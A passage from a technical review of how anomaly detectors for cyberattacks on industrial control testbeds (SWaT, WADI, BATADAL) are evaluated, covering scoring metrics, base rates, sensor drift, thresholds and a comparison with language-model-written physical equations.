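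Most earlier papers split the normal record into training and validation parts at a fixed time or did not explain how they split it. In SWaT, the last 30% of the normal record, about two days, differs significantly from the rest. A network trained on the first five days can therefore have unusually large validation errors, which distort both early stopping and the threshold. Fung and colleagues assign time points to the two parts at random, so that both contain readings from every day.

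Choosing validation data at random can hide overfitting. With one reading per second, a randomly chosen reading usually has near-identical neighbours in the training data, so an overfitted network can do well on it and still do badly the next week. A random split seems reasonable for comparing networks on a fixed data set, but a split by time gives an operator a more realistic estimate of the errors to expect on a new day.

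Fung and colleagues tested early stopping by training the same four-layer convolutional network three times from different random starts. Validation error stopped improving after the sixth epoch and then rose, and training diverged after 10 to 20 epochs. The same happened with every architecture and data set. Larger networks overfitted more without early stopping, but networks of any size overfitted only slightly with it. Some of the differences between architectures in earlier papers may therefore have come from training for too long.

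In the fourth step, a statistical test found 11 signals in SWaT and 10 in WADI whose normal readings were distributed differently in the training and test records. Removing them helped only on SWaT, which is surprising because Kravchik and Shabtai had credited much of their improvement on WADI to the same kind of cleaning. The step also requires readings from the test period, which an operator does not have when setting up a detector.

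Fung and colleagues also set aside 30% of each test record, attacks included, for tuning. For BATADAL they took the last 30%, because the first 30% contains no attacks. The comparison between networks is fair because all of them were tuned this way, but an operator would not have such attack data to tune on.

### Three ways to score the same alarms

The evaluation in 2022 also covered the scores themselves. F1 as defined so far is point-wise: it treats every moment as a separate case. A range-based F1 instead treats each uninterrupted attack and each uninterrupted alarm as one unit. In a simple version,

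$$P_{\text{range}}=\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\frac{|p_j\cap A|}{|p_j|},\qquad R_{\text{range}}=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i=1}^{N_a}\frac{|a_i\cap P|}{|a_i|}$$

where $p_j$ is an alarm, $a_i$ an attack, $P$ all the alarm time and $A$ all the attack time. Precision is then the average share of an alarm that falls within an attack, and recall is the average share of an attack that the detector flags. A ten-minute attack counts as much as a ten-hour one. Other versions add a bonus for early detection or a penalty for breaking one attack into many alarms.

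Point adjustment is a third method, common in time-series research. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the scorer counts the whole attack as flagged and then calculates the ordinary F1.

Suppose an attack lasts ten steps. Detector A flags all ten but also raises three false alarms of one step each. Detector B flags only the last five steps and raises no false alarms.

| Score | Detector A | Detector B | Higher score |
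|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise F1 | 0.87 | 0.67 | A |
| Range-based F1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | B |
| F1 after point adjustment | 0.87 | 1.00 | B |

Scored point by point, A has a precision of 10/13 and perfect recall. Under the range-based score, only one of A's four alarms is correct, so its precision drops to 0.25. Point adjustment counts the five steps B missed as detected. If B had flagged only one step of the attack, its point-wise and range-based scores would both fall to 0.18, below A's, but its adjusted score would stay at 1.00.

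Which detector is better depends on the plant. An operator who has to send someone to check every alarm may prefer B, and one who fears a fast overflow may prefer A.

Point adjustment is the hardest of the three to defend, because it rewards guessing. A detector that flags 1% of all seconds in the SWaT test record at random will almost certainly hit a ten-minute attack at least once, and has a 63% chance of hitting a 100-second attack. It would flag about 4,000 of the 395,000 normal seconds, and after adjustment nearly all of the 55,000 attack seconds would count as detected. Its F1 would rise from 0.02 point-wise to about 0.96 after adjustment, higher than nearly every score in the literature.

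Point-wise F1 has its own problem on SWaT because a single long attack accounts for 63% of all attack readings, as Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) report in *SoK*. They ran five published detectors on SWaT, none of them an autoencoder, and compared several scores. A forecasting network detected most of the attacks but missed the long one and had far lower recall than the other detectors. A detector based on automatically learned logical rules led on many scores, but a plot of its alarms showed so many brief false ones that Lamberts and colleagues judged it the least usable. Only one family of time-aware scores penalised it for these false alarms.

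Newer scores are not always better. As a check, Lamberts and colleagues included a detector that raised alarms at random half the time. One recent score, designed to be robust against random alarms, ranked it above two of the real detectors. The researchers recommend reporting several scores and plotting the alarms next to the attacks, which takes little effort and would have exposed most of these problems.

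They also reviewed 609 papers, published up to 2021, that proposed ways to detect intrusions in industrial systems. The papers cover network traffic as well as process data, so autoencoders are only a small part of the sample. On average a paper used 1.3 data sets, and 509 of the papers used only one. Point-wise measures made up 89.8% of the measures reported, and 157 papers gave no numerical measure. The average paper compared its detector with 0.5 others, although at least six earlier detectors had been evaluated on the same data set with the same measure. Papers that used SWaT averaged 2.4 comparisons. Most published detectors had therefore not been tested on a second plant or against an obvious competitor.

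### Range checks in place of a network

Some of these rivals are very simple, such as the four detectors that Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) built in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* Each detector treats every signal independently of the others. MinMax checks whether a value is too high or too low, and Gradient whether it changes too fast. Steadytime checks whether a signal has stayed constant for too long or too short a time. Histogram counts how often each value occurs within a window. The last two apply only to signals with at most ten different values, such as the states of pumps and valves.

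Each detector learns the lowest and highest value of its quantity from the record of normal operation, then widens that range by half its width on each side. After the usual scaling from 0 to 1, MinMax therefore accepts anything between −0.5 and 1.5. The threshold needs no tuning.

| Detector | Attacks detected, of 36 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 23 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
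| Gradient | 25 | 64 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Steadytime | 14 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Histogram | 13 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Any of the four | 27 | 23 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Twelve more complex detectors whose papers listed the attacks they found detected an average of 25.0 attacks. The best found 32, and one based on an autoencoder found 26. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to detect four of the nine attacks that the range checks missed, perhaps because some of those four were among the attacks that never took effect.

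Gradient's results show how misleading point-wise F1 can be. It detected more attacks than any of the other three checks, but a sudden jump lasts only a second or two, so it flagged almost none of the attack time. Steadytime found barely half as many attacks but has the best F1. With a recall of 0.75, it must have flagged much of the one long attack. Its F1 of 0.81 is close to the 0.817 that Kravchik and Shabtai reported for PCA on single readings and not far below their autoencoder's 0.844.

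Many of the attacks in SWaT push a signal out of its range or freeze it, and a detector can catch these from that signal alone. A high score on SWaT is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned how the sensors relate to one another.

The same checks detected 64% of the attacks on WADI, with an F1 of 0.50, and 86% on HAI, a testbed that models power generation, with an F1 of 0.55. On WDT, another water testbed, they detected only 22%, partly because some of its attacks, such as network scans, do not affect the physical process. The three complex detectors that Wolsing and colleagues ran for comparison did worse on all three datasets, but none was an undercomplete autoencoder, and Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder had reached an F1 of 0.750 on WADI. Wolsing and colleagues were also testing their own proposal, and they left out seven SWaT signals that departed from their training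 patterns, which probably reduced false alarms.

Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, tested methods on a simulated autoclave (a pressure vessel used in manufacturing) and also found that simple ones did very well.

Wolsing and colleagues did not use BATADAL, in which falsified readings mostly stay within their usual range. Range checks should therefore do much worse on it, which makes it a better test of whether an autoencoder can detect attacks that range checks miss.

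### Physical equations written by a language model

In November 2026, *PIA* ("physics-informed agents") reported a comparison of detectors on BATADAL. The paper proposes a method in which a language model writes the detector as a list of physical equations. For the comparison, the team trained six standard detectors on the same year of normal data and scored them on the seven test attacks. The figures are point-wise averages over five runs, except for PCA, which needs only one.

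| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| Equations written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.731 |
| PCA | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.504 |
| Autoencoder | 0.880 | 0.329 | 0.478 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.766 | 0.329 | 0.460 |
| LSTM forecasting network | 0.885 | 0.191 | 0.311 |

Two further baselines, an isolation forest and a pair of autoencoders trained against each other, scored 0.049 and 0.273.

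The language model works as an agent, meaning that it calls software tools and revises its work according to what they return. It receives a description of the plant and tools for examining the normal record, but it never sees an attack. For each relation that should hold in normal operation, it writes a target $g_k$ and a list of inputs $h_k$. An ordinary least-squares fit then supplies the constants $\theta_k$, and the residual of the equation is

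$$r_{k,t}=g_k(x_{\le t})-\theta_k^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}h_k(x_{\le t})\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For a tank, the target could be the change in level over an hour, and the inputs could be the flows in and out. The agent does not need the tank's area in advance, because fitting the equation estimates it. Other equations relate a pump's flow to its status and the pressure on either side of it, or require a reserve pump to have no flow while it is off.

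The tools fit each proposed equation on one part of the record of normal operation and test it on another. They return the number of false alarms and the equation's response to an artificial disturbance, such as an offset of half a standard deviation in one sensor. The agent drops or rewrites equations that are too noisy. An Opus session took 194 seconds on average and produced about twenty equations.

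The detector then runs without the language model. It divides each residual by the edge of that residual's normal range, averages the result over a short window, and raises an alarm if the largest average exceeds a threshold. The rule resembles Kravchik and Shabtai's, except that it takes the maximum over relations instead of signals.

Nearly every detector flagged attacks 10 and 11 throughout. In both, the attackers switched on a reserve pump and hid nothing. The methods differed clearly on the other attacks. The table gives the share of each attack during which the alarm was on.

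| Detector | Attack 8 | Attack 9 | Attack 12 | Attack 13 | Attack 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, Opus | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Equations, Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| PCA | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The attackers concealed attacks 8, 9, 12 and 13. The autoencoder and PCA usually detected the start of these attacks but lost them once the concealment took effect. In attack 13, however, the replayed readings from one pumping station no longer matched the live pressure at the neighboring station, and the equation linking the two kept the alarm on. No method detected attack 14, in which the attackers changed a tank level reading only on its way to a controller, while the reported level stayed in its normal band.

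### Why concealed attacks leave a small error

*PIA* offers an explanation that fits the theory of linear autoencoders. Most of the variation in a water network comes from daily demand and from pumps switching on and off, and a small code mainly captures this variation. Moderate offsets and replayed readings resemble it, so the autoencoder reconstructs them fairly well.

A second part of this is easy to see in PCA, whose error *Q* adds up the squared deviations in all the directions that the code leaves out, whether they are normally large or tiny. Suppose there are two such directions, a noisy one with a standard deviation of 3 and a tight relation between two pressures with a standard deviation of 0.2. In normal operation *Q* averages 9 + 0.04 = 9.04. If an attacker shifts the tight relation by 2, the average rises to 13.04. With normally distributed deviations, *Q* is above that level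 about 23% of the time in normal operation, so a usable threshold has to be much higher. An equation for the two pressures alone would show the same shift as ten standard deviations.

An autoencoder's average error hides violations of tight relations between signals in the same way. Dividing each signal's residual by its largest training value, as Kravchik and Shabtai do, helps only partly, because it accounts for noise in individual signals but not in the relations between them. For example, a pressure can vary a lot and still obey an exact equation. Dividing the error in each direction by that direction's normal variance would in principle give PCA some of the same sensitivity, but tiny deviations in directions with almost no variance can then raise false alarms.

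The agent's tests on data seem to matter more than its knowledge of hydraulics. Opus's F1 fell by 0.28 when the team took away the tools and left only the plant description. When they kept the tools but hid the description and replaced all signal names with anonymous labels, its F1 was still 0.858. The second result also eases the worry that the model had memorized BATADAL, a public benchmark since 2017, from its training text.

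The comparison is not independent, because the team tested its own method and chose the settings of the competing methods. An older result suggests that those methods could have performed better. In the 2017 competition, a team using PCA reached an F1 of 0.91 on the same seven attacks, compared with 0.878 for the new detector. The two results are not strictly comparable, however, because the contestants could practise on a second file with labelled attacks, which *PIA* reserved for evaluation.

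### From 0.919 to 0.478

Kravchik and Shabtai reported an F1 of 0.919 for an undercomplete autoencoder on the BATADAL test attacks, while *PIA* reports 0.478. PCA's score fell nearly as far, from 0.875 to 0.504. PCA has no random element, so the difference must come from how the two groups set it up and tested it. The simplest explanation is that setup and testing also account for most of the autoencoder's drop, and that the test rules affect the score more than the network does.

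Most of the decline was in recall, which fell from 0.86 to 0.33, while the autoencoder's precision fell from 0.99 to 0.88. Several differences between the tests could have contributed.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | *PIA* |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | best run | average of five runs |
| Threshold | chosen together with a persistence window, under a limit on false alarms | a high quantile of the score on normal data |
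| Brief errors | persistence window | smoothing of the score |
| Tuning | compared many designs by how well they detected the attacks | used the attacks only for the final evaluation |

The labels may also differ. *PIA* takes them from the attack schedules the organisers published, and moving the start or end of an attack by a few hours would change the score slightly.

Reporting the best run instead of an average can explain at most 0.055 of the 0.441 gap, because Kravchik and Shabtai's averages for the autoencoder were between 0.864 and 0.889.

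The choice of threshold also cannot fully explain the gap between the results. *PIA* reports an average precision of 0.664 for the autoencoder, a measure that summarises a detector's precision over all possible thresholds. Kravchik and Shabtai's best run flagged about 348 of the 407 attack hours, with about three hours of false alarms. Raising the threshold from there could only have reduced the false alarms, so that run's average precision must have been at least 0.82. The errors must therefore have differed between the two evaluations, because of the data preparation, the network's settings, the smoothing or the way the signals were combined.

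No published study appears to have changed these factors one at a time. Such a study would take little compute, since a small autoencoder trains on BATADAL in under a minute, and engineers would learn much more from it than from another new architecture. Until someone does it, neither 0.919 nor 0.478 is a good forecast of performance in a plant. The lower figure is closer to what an engineer might get from a standard recipe without any attacks to tune on, but the team that reported it was promoting a rival method and had little reason to improve it.

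### Other benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Scores on SWaT were also low in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches* (Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek, 2026), which compared five networks on six data sets. A convolutional autoencoder, with a threshold taken from validation errors, had the best F1 on SWaT at 0.509. The other four networks scored between 0.256 and 0.364. On BATADAL the autoencoder scored 0.590, below a plain convolutional network at 0.620.

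These figures come from yet another test, because Gümüş and colleagues split each record chronologically and tested on the last 15%. The autoencoder's accuracy of 0.944 and F1 of 0.509 imply that attacks made up at most about 8.5% of the test readings, compared with 12% in the standard SWaT test record. A smaller share of attacks by itself tends to lower F1. On three sets of network traffic, nearly all the neural networks scored close to 1.0. Gümüş and colleagues conclude that the data set influences the result more than the architecture does, which agrees with the 2022 evaluation.

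*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) compared three rules for combining the errors of many signals into one alarm: averaging the errors, raising an alarm if any one signal exceeds its threshold, and taking a majority vote among the signals. The best rule depended on the data set and hardly on the network's settings. The any-signal rule usually worked better for short anomalies, while averaging and voting worked better on SWaT, which has long attacks.

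Boggia and colleagues scored detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for guessing. The paired autoencoders that scored an F1 of 0.273 on BATADAL in *PIA* reached a coefficient of 0.838 on SWaT in their study. The two measures are not interchangeable, and they cut SWaT to a tenth of its size for this model and reported the best combining rule for each data set. Even so, the two papers would leave readers with very different opinions of the method.

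The same study tested the effect of anomalies in supposedly normal training data. On a set of water quality records, 1.43% contamination lowered a reconstruction network's coefficient from 0.760 to 0.631. An operator who unknowingly trains on data recorded during an intrusion could lose accuracy in the same way.

The broadest comparison concerns faults, not attacks. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) ran 30 detectors on records from a small distillation plant in Germany, using one procedure and an overlap-based F1. The detectors averaged 0.532, compared with 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades. They attribute the gap to real faults that develop gradually, sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulation, and controllers that hide faults by compensating for them. They also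 cite a finding that an untrained LSTM autoencoder can exceed 0.93 on the simulated plant, which suggests that the simulated test is easy.

Even 0.532 may overstate how well the detectors work. Between 25% and 41% of the test readings were faulty, depending on the chemicals in use, so a constant alarm would have a point-wise F1 of 0.40 to 0.58. It would get a lower overlap-based score, so the comparison is only rough.

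In this study, unlike those of SWaT, neural networks scored higher than simpler methods. The best network on each of the three data sets averaged 0.624, and the best simple method 0.562. But the study tested 26 networks and only four simple methods, and the best of 26 will tend to score higher than the best of four even if the two groups are equally good. The best single detector across all three data sets averaged 0.590, less than 0.03 above the simple methods' 0.562.

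## False alarms, changing plants and the limits of a threshold

Benchmark records contain far more attack time than a working plant is likely to have. Attacks take up about 12% of the SWaT test record, but a plant may run for years without one, so most alarms in practice may be false. At one reading a second, the error in an unchanged plant will exceed even a threshold set at the 99.95th percentile of normal error about 43 times a day.

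### Precision when attacks are rare

Let π be the share of readings under attack, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of normal readings that the detector flags. Precision is then

$$P=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Kravchik and Shabtai reported a precision of 0.890 and a recall of 0.803 for their autoencoder on SWaT, and Zhou and colleagues put the share of attack readings in the test record at 12.14%. Solving for *f* gives

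$$f=\frac{r\pi(1-P)}{P(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.803\times0.1214\times0.110}{0.890\times0.8786}\approx0.0137.$$

The detector therefore flags about 1.4% of normal operation, or 20 minutes a day. Suppose that only one reading in 10,000 is taken during an attack, or 53 minutes a year. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall from 89% to about 0.6%. Over the year, the detector would flag 42 minutes of attack and 120 hours of normal operation.

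| Share of readings under attack | Precision | False-alarm time per hour of attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 12.14% (SWaT test record) | 0.890 | 7 minutes |
| 1% | 0.37 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.055 | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.006 | 171 hours |

In the last row, half of the flagged time would be real attack time only if the false-positive rate dropped to about 0.008%, or seven seconds of false alarms a day, with no loss of recall.

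Which detector looks best also depends on how rare attacks are. The improved autoencoder of Aslam and colleagues has a lower F1 on SWaT than Kravchik and Shabtai's detector, but its precision of 0.993 and recall of 0.673 imply a false-positive rate of only 0.07%. If one reading in 10,000 were under attack, its precision would be about 9%, some 16 times that of Kravchik and Shabtai's detector. F1 on SWaT reflects the balance of false alarms and missed attacks in a plant that is under attack an eighth of the time.

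These figures assume that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from SWaT to another plant, and they could be wrong in either direction. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tank needs time to return to its normal level after an attack. Alarms in that period count as false because the period is labelled normal, although the plant is still disturbed. A plant without attacks would have no such alarms, so 1.4% may be too high. But Kravchik and Shabtai looked at the test period when they chose which signals to keep, which probably lowered the false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were a tenth of 1.4%, precision in the last row would be only about 5.5%.

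The calculation also counts flagged time, not separate alarms, so 20 minutes a day could be one long alarm or dozens of short ones.

### What a persistence window removes

A persistence window suppresses brief errors, so its effect depends on how the crossings cluster. Suppose each crossing has a probability of 0.5 of being followed by another at the next reading. The 43 daily crossings form about 22 short runs. With *w* = 12, a run must last at least 13 readings to raise an alarm. Only one run in 4,096 lasts that long, so the operator would get a false alarm about twice a year. If the probability is 0.9, the 43 crossings form about four runs a day. More than a quarter of these last long enough to raise an alarm, so the operator would get about one false alarm a day.

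This delays the alarm by 12 seconds here, and any shorter disturbance goes undetected. *DAICS* measured this trade-off for a forecasting detector that already required 30 consecutive abnormal readings. On SWaT, the detector raised 645 false alarms, or 6.6 an hour. Adding a waiting time before each alarm reached the technician had the following effect.

| Extra waiting time | False alarms per hour | Attacks detected, of 36 |
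|---|---|---|
| none | 6.6 | 33 |
| 5 seconds | 1.96 | 33 |
| 20 seconds | 0.95 | 28 |

Waiting 5 seconds before raising an alarm had almost no drawback, but extending the wait to 20 seconds meant missing five more attacks. On WADI, a 20-second wait cut the alarm rate from 5.3 to 1.95 an hour, but even a 5-second wait reduced precision and recall. The paper describes 6.6 interventions an hour as manageable for a testbed. That is one every nine minutes, and even the lowest rate in the table amounts to 23 a day.

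No practical window helps if the error stays high for hours, and a lasting change in the plant can have exactly that effect.

### Drift between the training and test records

The training record has to cover the plant's normal behaviour, and Kravchik and Shabtai note that this includes the transitions between states. SWaT's training week falls short of this. According to *DAICS*, the reserve pump P102 was recorded in only one state throughout that week but entered a second during normal operation in the test period. One of WADI's flow meters never exceeded 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training but reached 3.3 in the test. The documentation of the two data sets doesn't explain these changes, and *DAICS* assumes they are harmless because they occur outside the attacks.

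Kravchik and Shabtai looked for such changes with a modified Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each signal, let $F_1(x)$ be the share of training readings at or below *x*, and $F_2(x)$ the same share for the test readings. The original test takes the largest gap between the two curves, while the modified version takes the area between them:

$$\text{K-S}=\sup_x\left|F_1(x)-F_2(x)\right|,\qquad \text{K-S}^*=\int_x\left|F_1(x)-F_2(x)\right|dx.$$

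The difference matters for signals that hardly vary. Suppose a scaled pressure is always 0.50 in training and always 0.51 in the test. The original statistic is 1, its maximum, because the two sets of readings don't overlap. It would also be 1 if the pressure had moved from 0.2 to 0.7. The modified statistic is 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it measures how far the readings have moved.

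In SWaT, the tank level LIT101 had nearly the same distribution in both records. The analyser AIT401 had shifted slightly, which was a large change by the original test and a small one by the modified test. Another analyser, AIT201, had a completely different distribution, and many other signals differed greatly. In the simulated BATADAL data, only one of the 43 signals differed markedly. Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that researchers need to check any finding in a realistic setting. A detector's low false alarm rate on BATADAL is weak evidence that it would raise few false alarms in a physical plant.

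A signal can pass the modified test and still cause false alarms. For example, if the network's largest training residual for the first pressure were 0.004, a shift of 0.01 could produce a normalised residual of 2.5, enough to cross a threshold of 1.5. The test also checks one signal at a time, so it misses a change in how two signals relate if each keeps its usual spread of values.

Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, found that readings from SWaT's chemical analysers shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal week and the attack record. They attribute this to chemicals running low and deposits building up on the probes, not to any attack. Their detector is an undercomplete autoencoder that compresses ten consecutive readings into a code of 24 numbers. With the analysers included, its precision was 0.16 and its F1 was 0.27. F1 rose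 to 0.756 after they removed the analysers and fixed a scaling fault that had divided six constant signals by a number close to zero. They report the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Drift can also defeat a threshold that looks cautious. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, took the stored residuals of five existing detectors, none of them a plain undercomplete autoencoder, and scored them all with the same formula:

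$$e_t=\tfrac12\,(r_t-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r_t-\mu).$$

Here $r_t$ is the list of residuals at time *t*, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the residuals on normal training data. The formula gives extra weight to deviations in combinations of signals that normally vary little. Shi and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its training scores, so 1% of normal readings should have exceeded it. On the SWaT test record, 78% to 80% of normal readings exceeded the threshold for four of the detectors, compared with 1.3% for the fifth, which derives equations for the process from normal data.

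A scoring rule that is sensitive to tight relations between signals also produces false alarms like these. Kravchik and Shabtai's scores imply a far lower false-alarm rate, 1.4%, partly because they used a different rule and had removed the signals that drifted most.

### Dropping the signals that drift

Removing unstable signals is simple and can work very well, but the detector then no longer monitors them. SWaT's analysers measure water chemistry, and one of the staged attacks raised the reading of analyser AIT504. Without the analysers, a detector could detect such an attack only if it also disturbed a flow, level, pump or valve. An operator who cares most about water quality would be removing the most relevant signals. Separate range limits could still cover them, but limits wide enough to allow for drift would miss moderate changes.

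An engineer installing a detector also can't choose signals by comparing the training and test records, as Kravchik and Shabtai did. They also used test-period data in an alarm rule based on standard deviations, which worked better on SWaT when they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the residuals from the test period instead of the training period. They describe updating these statistics as common practice in online detection, but a live detector can use only readings that have already arrived, while statistics from a complete test record also include later ones. A newly installed detector would therefore probably score lower.

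Kravchik and Shabtai offer two alternatives for cases where no test data exist. One is to split the training record, for instance into halves, and compare the distributions of the parts. The operator already has the data for this, and it would catch a signal that drifts from day to day. But a record that covers only a week can't reveal the fouling of a probe that takes a month to foul. A longer training record would help, preferably one that spans a cleaning or a refill of chemicals.

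The alternative is to repeat the comparison periodically during operation and retrain the model if a signal has changed significantly. This handles slow changes, but someone has to decide whether the new readings are normal. If an intruder has been falsifying a sensor for weeks, retraining on the recent record would teach the network to accept the false values.

### Updating the detector while the plant runs

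*DAICS* automates part of this work. A small second network forecasts the detector's error from its errors over roughly the previous minute. The threshold is the highest recent forecast plus a fixed margin, so it rises when noise increases the error. A median filter over 59 readings keeps a brief spike from raising it. A technician can also mark an alarm as false, and the detector then retrains the part of the network responsible for the sensors involved. Each update takes less than a second.

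| Data set | Retraining after false alarms | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | off | 1,251 | 0.777 |
| SWaT | on | 645 | 0.889 |
| WADI | off | 684 | 0.562 |
| WADI | on | 226 | 0.804 |

The comparison switched off only the retraining, and with the moving threshold still on, the detector raised more than a thousand false alarms on SWaT. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from telling the detector which alarms were false. The paper mentions no human technician in the tests, so these answers presumably came from the data set's labels. That would make the simulated technician faster and more reliable than a real one. A technician who dismisses a true alarm would train the detector to ignore that attack.

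A moving threshold can also adapt to an attack without human error. If falsified readings increase the error slowly enough, the forecast used to set the threshold rises too, and the error never gets far above the threshold. This was not a serious problem for *DAICS*, which detected 33 of the 36 SWaT attacks, but many of those attacks began abruptly.

Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence of absorption. They replaced each score with its rank among the scores from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. SWaT's longest attack lasts about ten hours, so by its end the attack filled about nine of the window's twelve hours, and its scores were being ranked mostly against each other. Ranking lowered the AUC by 0.19 to 0.22 for three of the five detectors. When they left that attack out of the evaluation, ranking raised the AUC slightly.

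They also tested hourly updates of μ and Σ from recent data, with a guard that paused the updates while alarms were unusually frequent. On WADI, AUC rose by 0.20 to 0.34 for three detectors. On SWaT, it fell by 0.37 for the equation-based detector, which had hardly drifted. The guard helped in some cases, but it can't pause the updates during an attack that raises few alarms.

Updating is therefore a bad default. Shi and colleagues tested a simple check for deciding when to update. They calculated the median score for each hour of the recording and compared the median of those hourly values with the score expected if nothing had changed. They kept the old reference if this overall median was less than three times the expected score and recommended an update if it was more than ten times. The check requires no attack labels. Across 15 combinations of detector and data set, the average AUC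 was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with updates in every case, and 0.809 with updates only where the check recommended them.

The check marked seven combinations for updating, and four of them improved. All eight that it did not mark would have got worse with an update. But the check used the whole recording, so an operator could not have applied it in this form during the test period. It also worked poorly on a set of short chemical batches, where only 5 of the 17 recordings it marked for updating improved.

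Changing the threshold alone is sometimes enough. For one detector on SWaT, setting it at the 99th percentile of recent scores cut the false-positive rate from about 80% to 3.3%, with a recall of 71%. For another, the same change left a false-positive rate of 10.4% and a recall of only 16%, while updating μ and Σ gave a false-positive rate of 1.3% and a recall of 35%. An engineer can try changing the threshold first and check for false alarms on recent data believed to be normal, but can't measure recall without attacks to test on.

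### Sensitivity to settings and surroundings

A detector that works only with carefully chosen settings is of little use to an operator who has no attack data to tune it with. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random combinations of settings for each of four detectors trained on normal data, none of which was an undercomplete autoencoder. They tested the MinMax range check, a detector based on automatically learned rules, TABOR, which combines two probabilistic models, and a neural network that processes sequences.

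The range check worked well on SWaT with almost any sensible margin, with a median F1 of 0.80 and a best of 0.82. TABOR's best F1 was 0.79, but its median was only 0.15, because several of its settings have to work together. The rule-based detector's published scores were far above those from typical settings. For example, its published recall on WADI was 0.47, while the median was 0.20.

Borrowing settings from another plant did not solve the problem. Wolsing and colleagues took each detector's ten best combinations of settings on one data set and applied them to the others. The resulting F1 was on average 0.18 below the best achievable, and no better than with randomly chosen settings.

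This seems to contradict the 2022 evaluation by Fung and colleagues, who found that reconstruction-based detectors perform well over a wide range of settings. Wolsing and colleagues attribute the difference to having tested a more varied set of detectors. They also object that Fung and colleagues used attack samples to choose the settings they tested. The 2022 result is more relevant to undercomplete autoencoders because it covers that type of network, but it mostly concerns the network's size and shape. The choice of signals, scaling and threshold can still make a large difference, as the jump from 0.27 to 0.756 in Nijsse and colleagues' autoencoder shows.

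The amount of normal data matters as well. Wolsing and colleagues shortened the training records step by step and found that all four detectors did nearly as well on SWaT and BATADAL with about half the data. On WADI, performance often dropped quickly, and two detectors were still improving as the record approached its full two weeks. Scores tended to fall suddenly, probably because a particular event was no longer in the training data. It is hard to know in advance whether a record contains all the events that matter.

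A scoring rule that is better at separating attacks from normal operation can still raise more false alarms than intended. On HAI, the power-generation testbed, Shi and colleagues compared two scoring rules for the same residuals, with both thresholds set to flag 0.5% of normal readings. The better rule flagged 2.19%, more than four times the intended share, while the weaker rule flagged 0.51%. The better rule also had much higher recall, 72% against 38%, so an operator might still prefer it. But the operator cannot predict the number of false alarms from the threshold's percentile alone.

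Conditions around the plant can change too. Sobonski and Roedig varied the background conditions of their simulated autoclave and found that the fluctuations posed a significant challenge for detection. *DAICS* added random noise to the sensor readings in the SWaT test record and reran the convolutional network that Kravchik and Shabtai had published in 2018. The network still flagged nearly all 36 attacks, but only because it classified most of the record as abnormal, and its precision averaged about 0.31. Its alarm rule compares residuals with fixed statistics and a fixed threshold, so noise that enlarges every residual triggers alarms throughout the record. An autoencoder with a fixed threshold has the same weakness.

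Noise affected *DAICS*'s own detector differently. Its threshold adjusted, but recall fell and the detector missed more of the short attacks. Noise can briefly push the error below the threshold during an attack, which restarts the persistence count. A long persistence window therefore works less well in a noisy plant than in tests on clean data.

### Small and slow deviations

Anything that reduces false alarms also hides weak attacks. *DAICS* missed three SWaT attacks, two of which had no visible effect on the plant. In the third, the attackers lowered the reading of a tank level sensor, hoping to make the tank overflow. The attack was shorter than similar ones and started while the level was already falling, so the false readings differed little from the detector's predictions.

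Slow changes are difficult to detect for a more basic reason. The flows into and out of a tank determine how fast its level changes, but not the level itself. An autoencoder that receives 30 seconds of readings can check whether the level changed as the flows imply during that time. It can't add up small discrepancies over an hour, because it processes each sequence separately. In one SWaT attack, the attackers lowered the reading of LIT301 by 1 mm per second. Zhou and colleagues found that this level stayed between 780 and 1,020 mm in training, so the false change over 30 seconds is an eighth of the normal range, large enough to stand out. A slower change produces a proportionally smaller error in each sequence and may never cross the threshold, however far the reading drifts from the true level.

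Longer sequences would help, but the autoencoder's size grows with the square of their length. The cumulative sum suits this problem better in principle, despite its poor overall results in Kravchik and Shabtai's tests. But a constant error in a flow meter also adds up, so the sum can trigger a false alarm after a few days without an attack.

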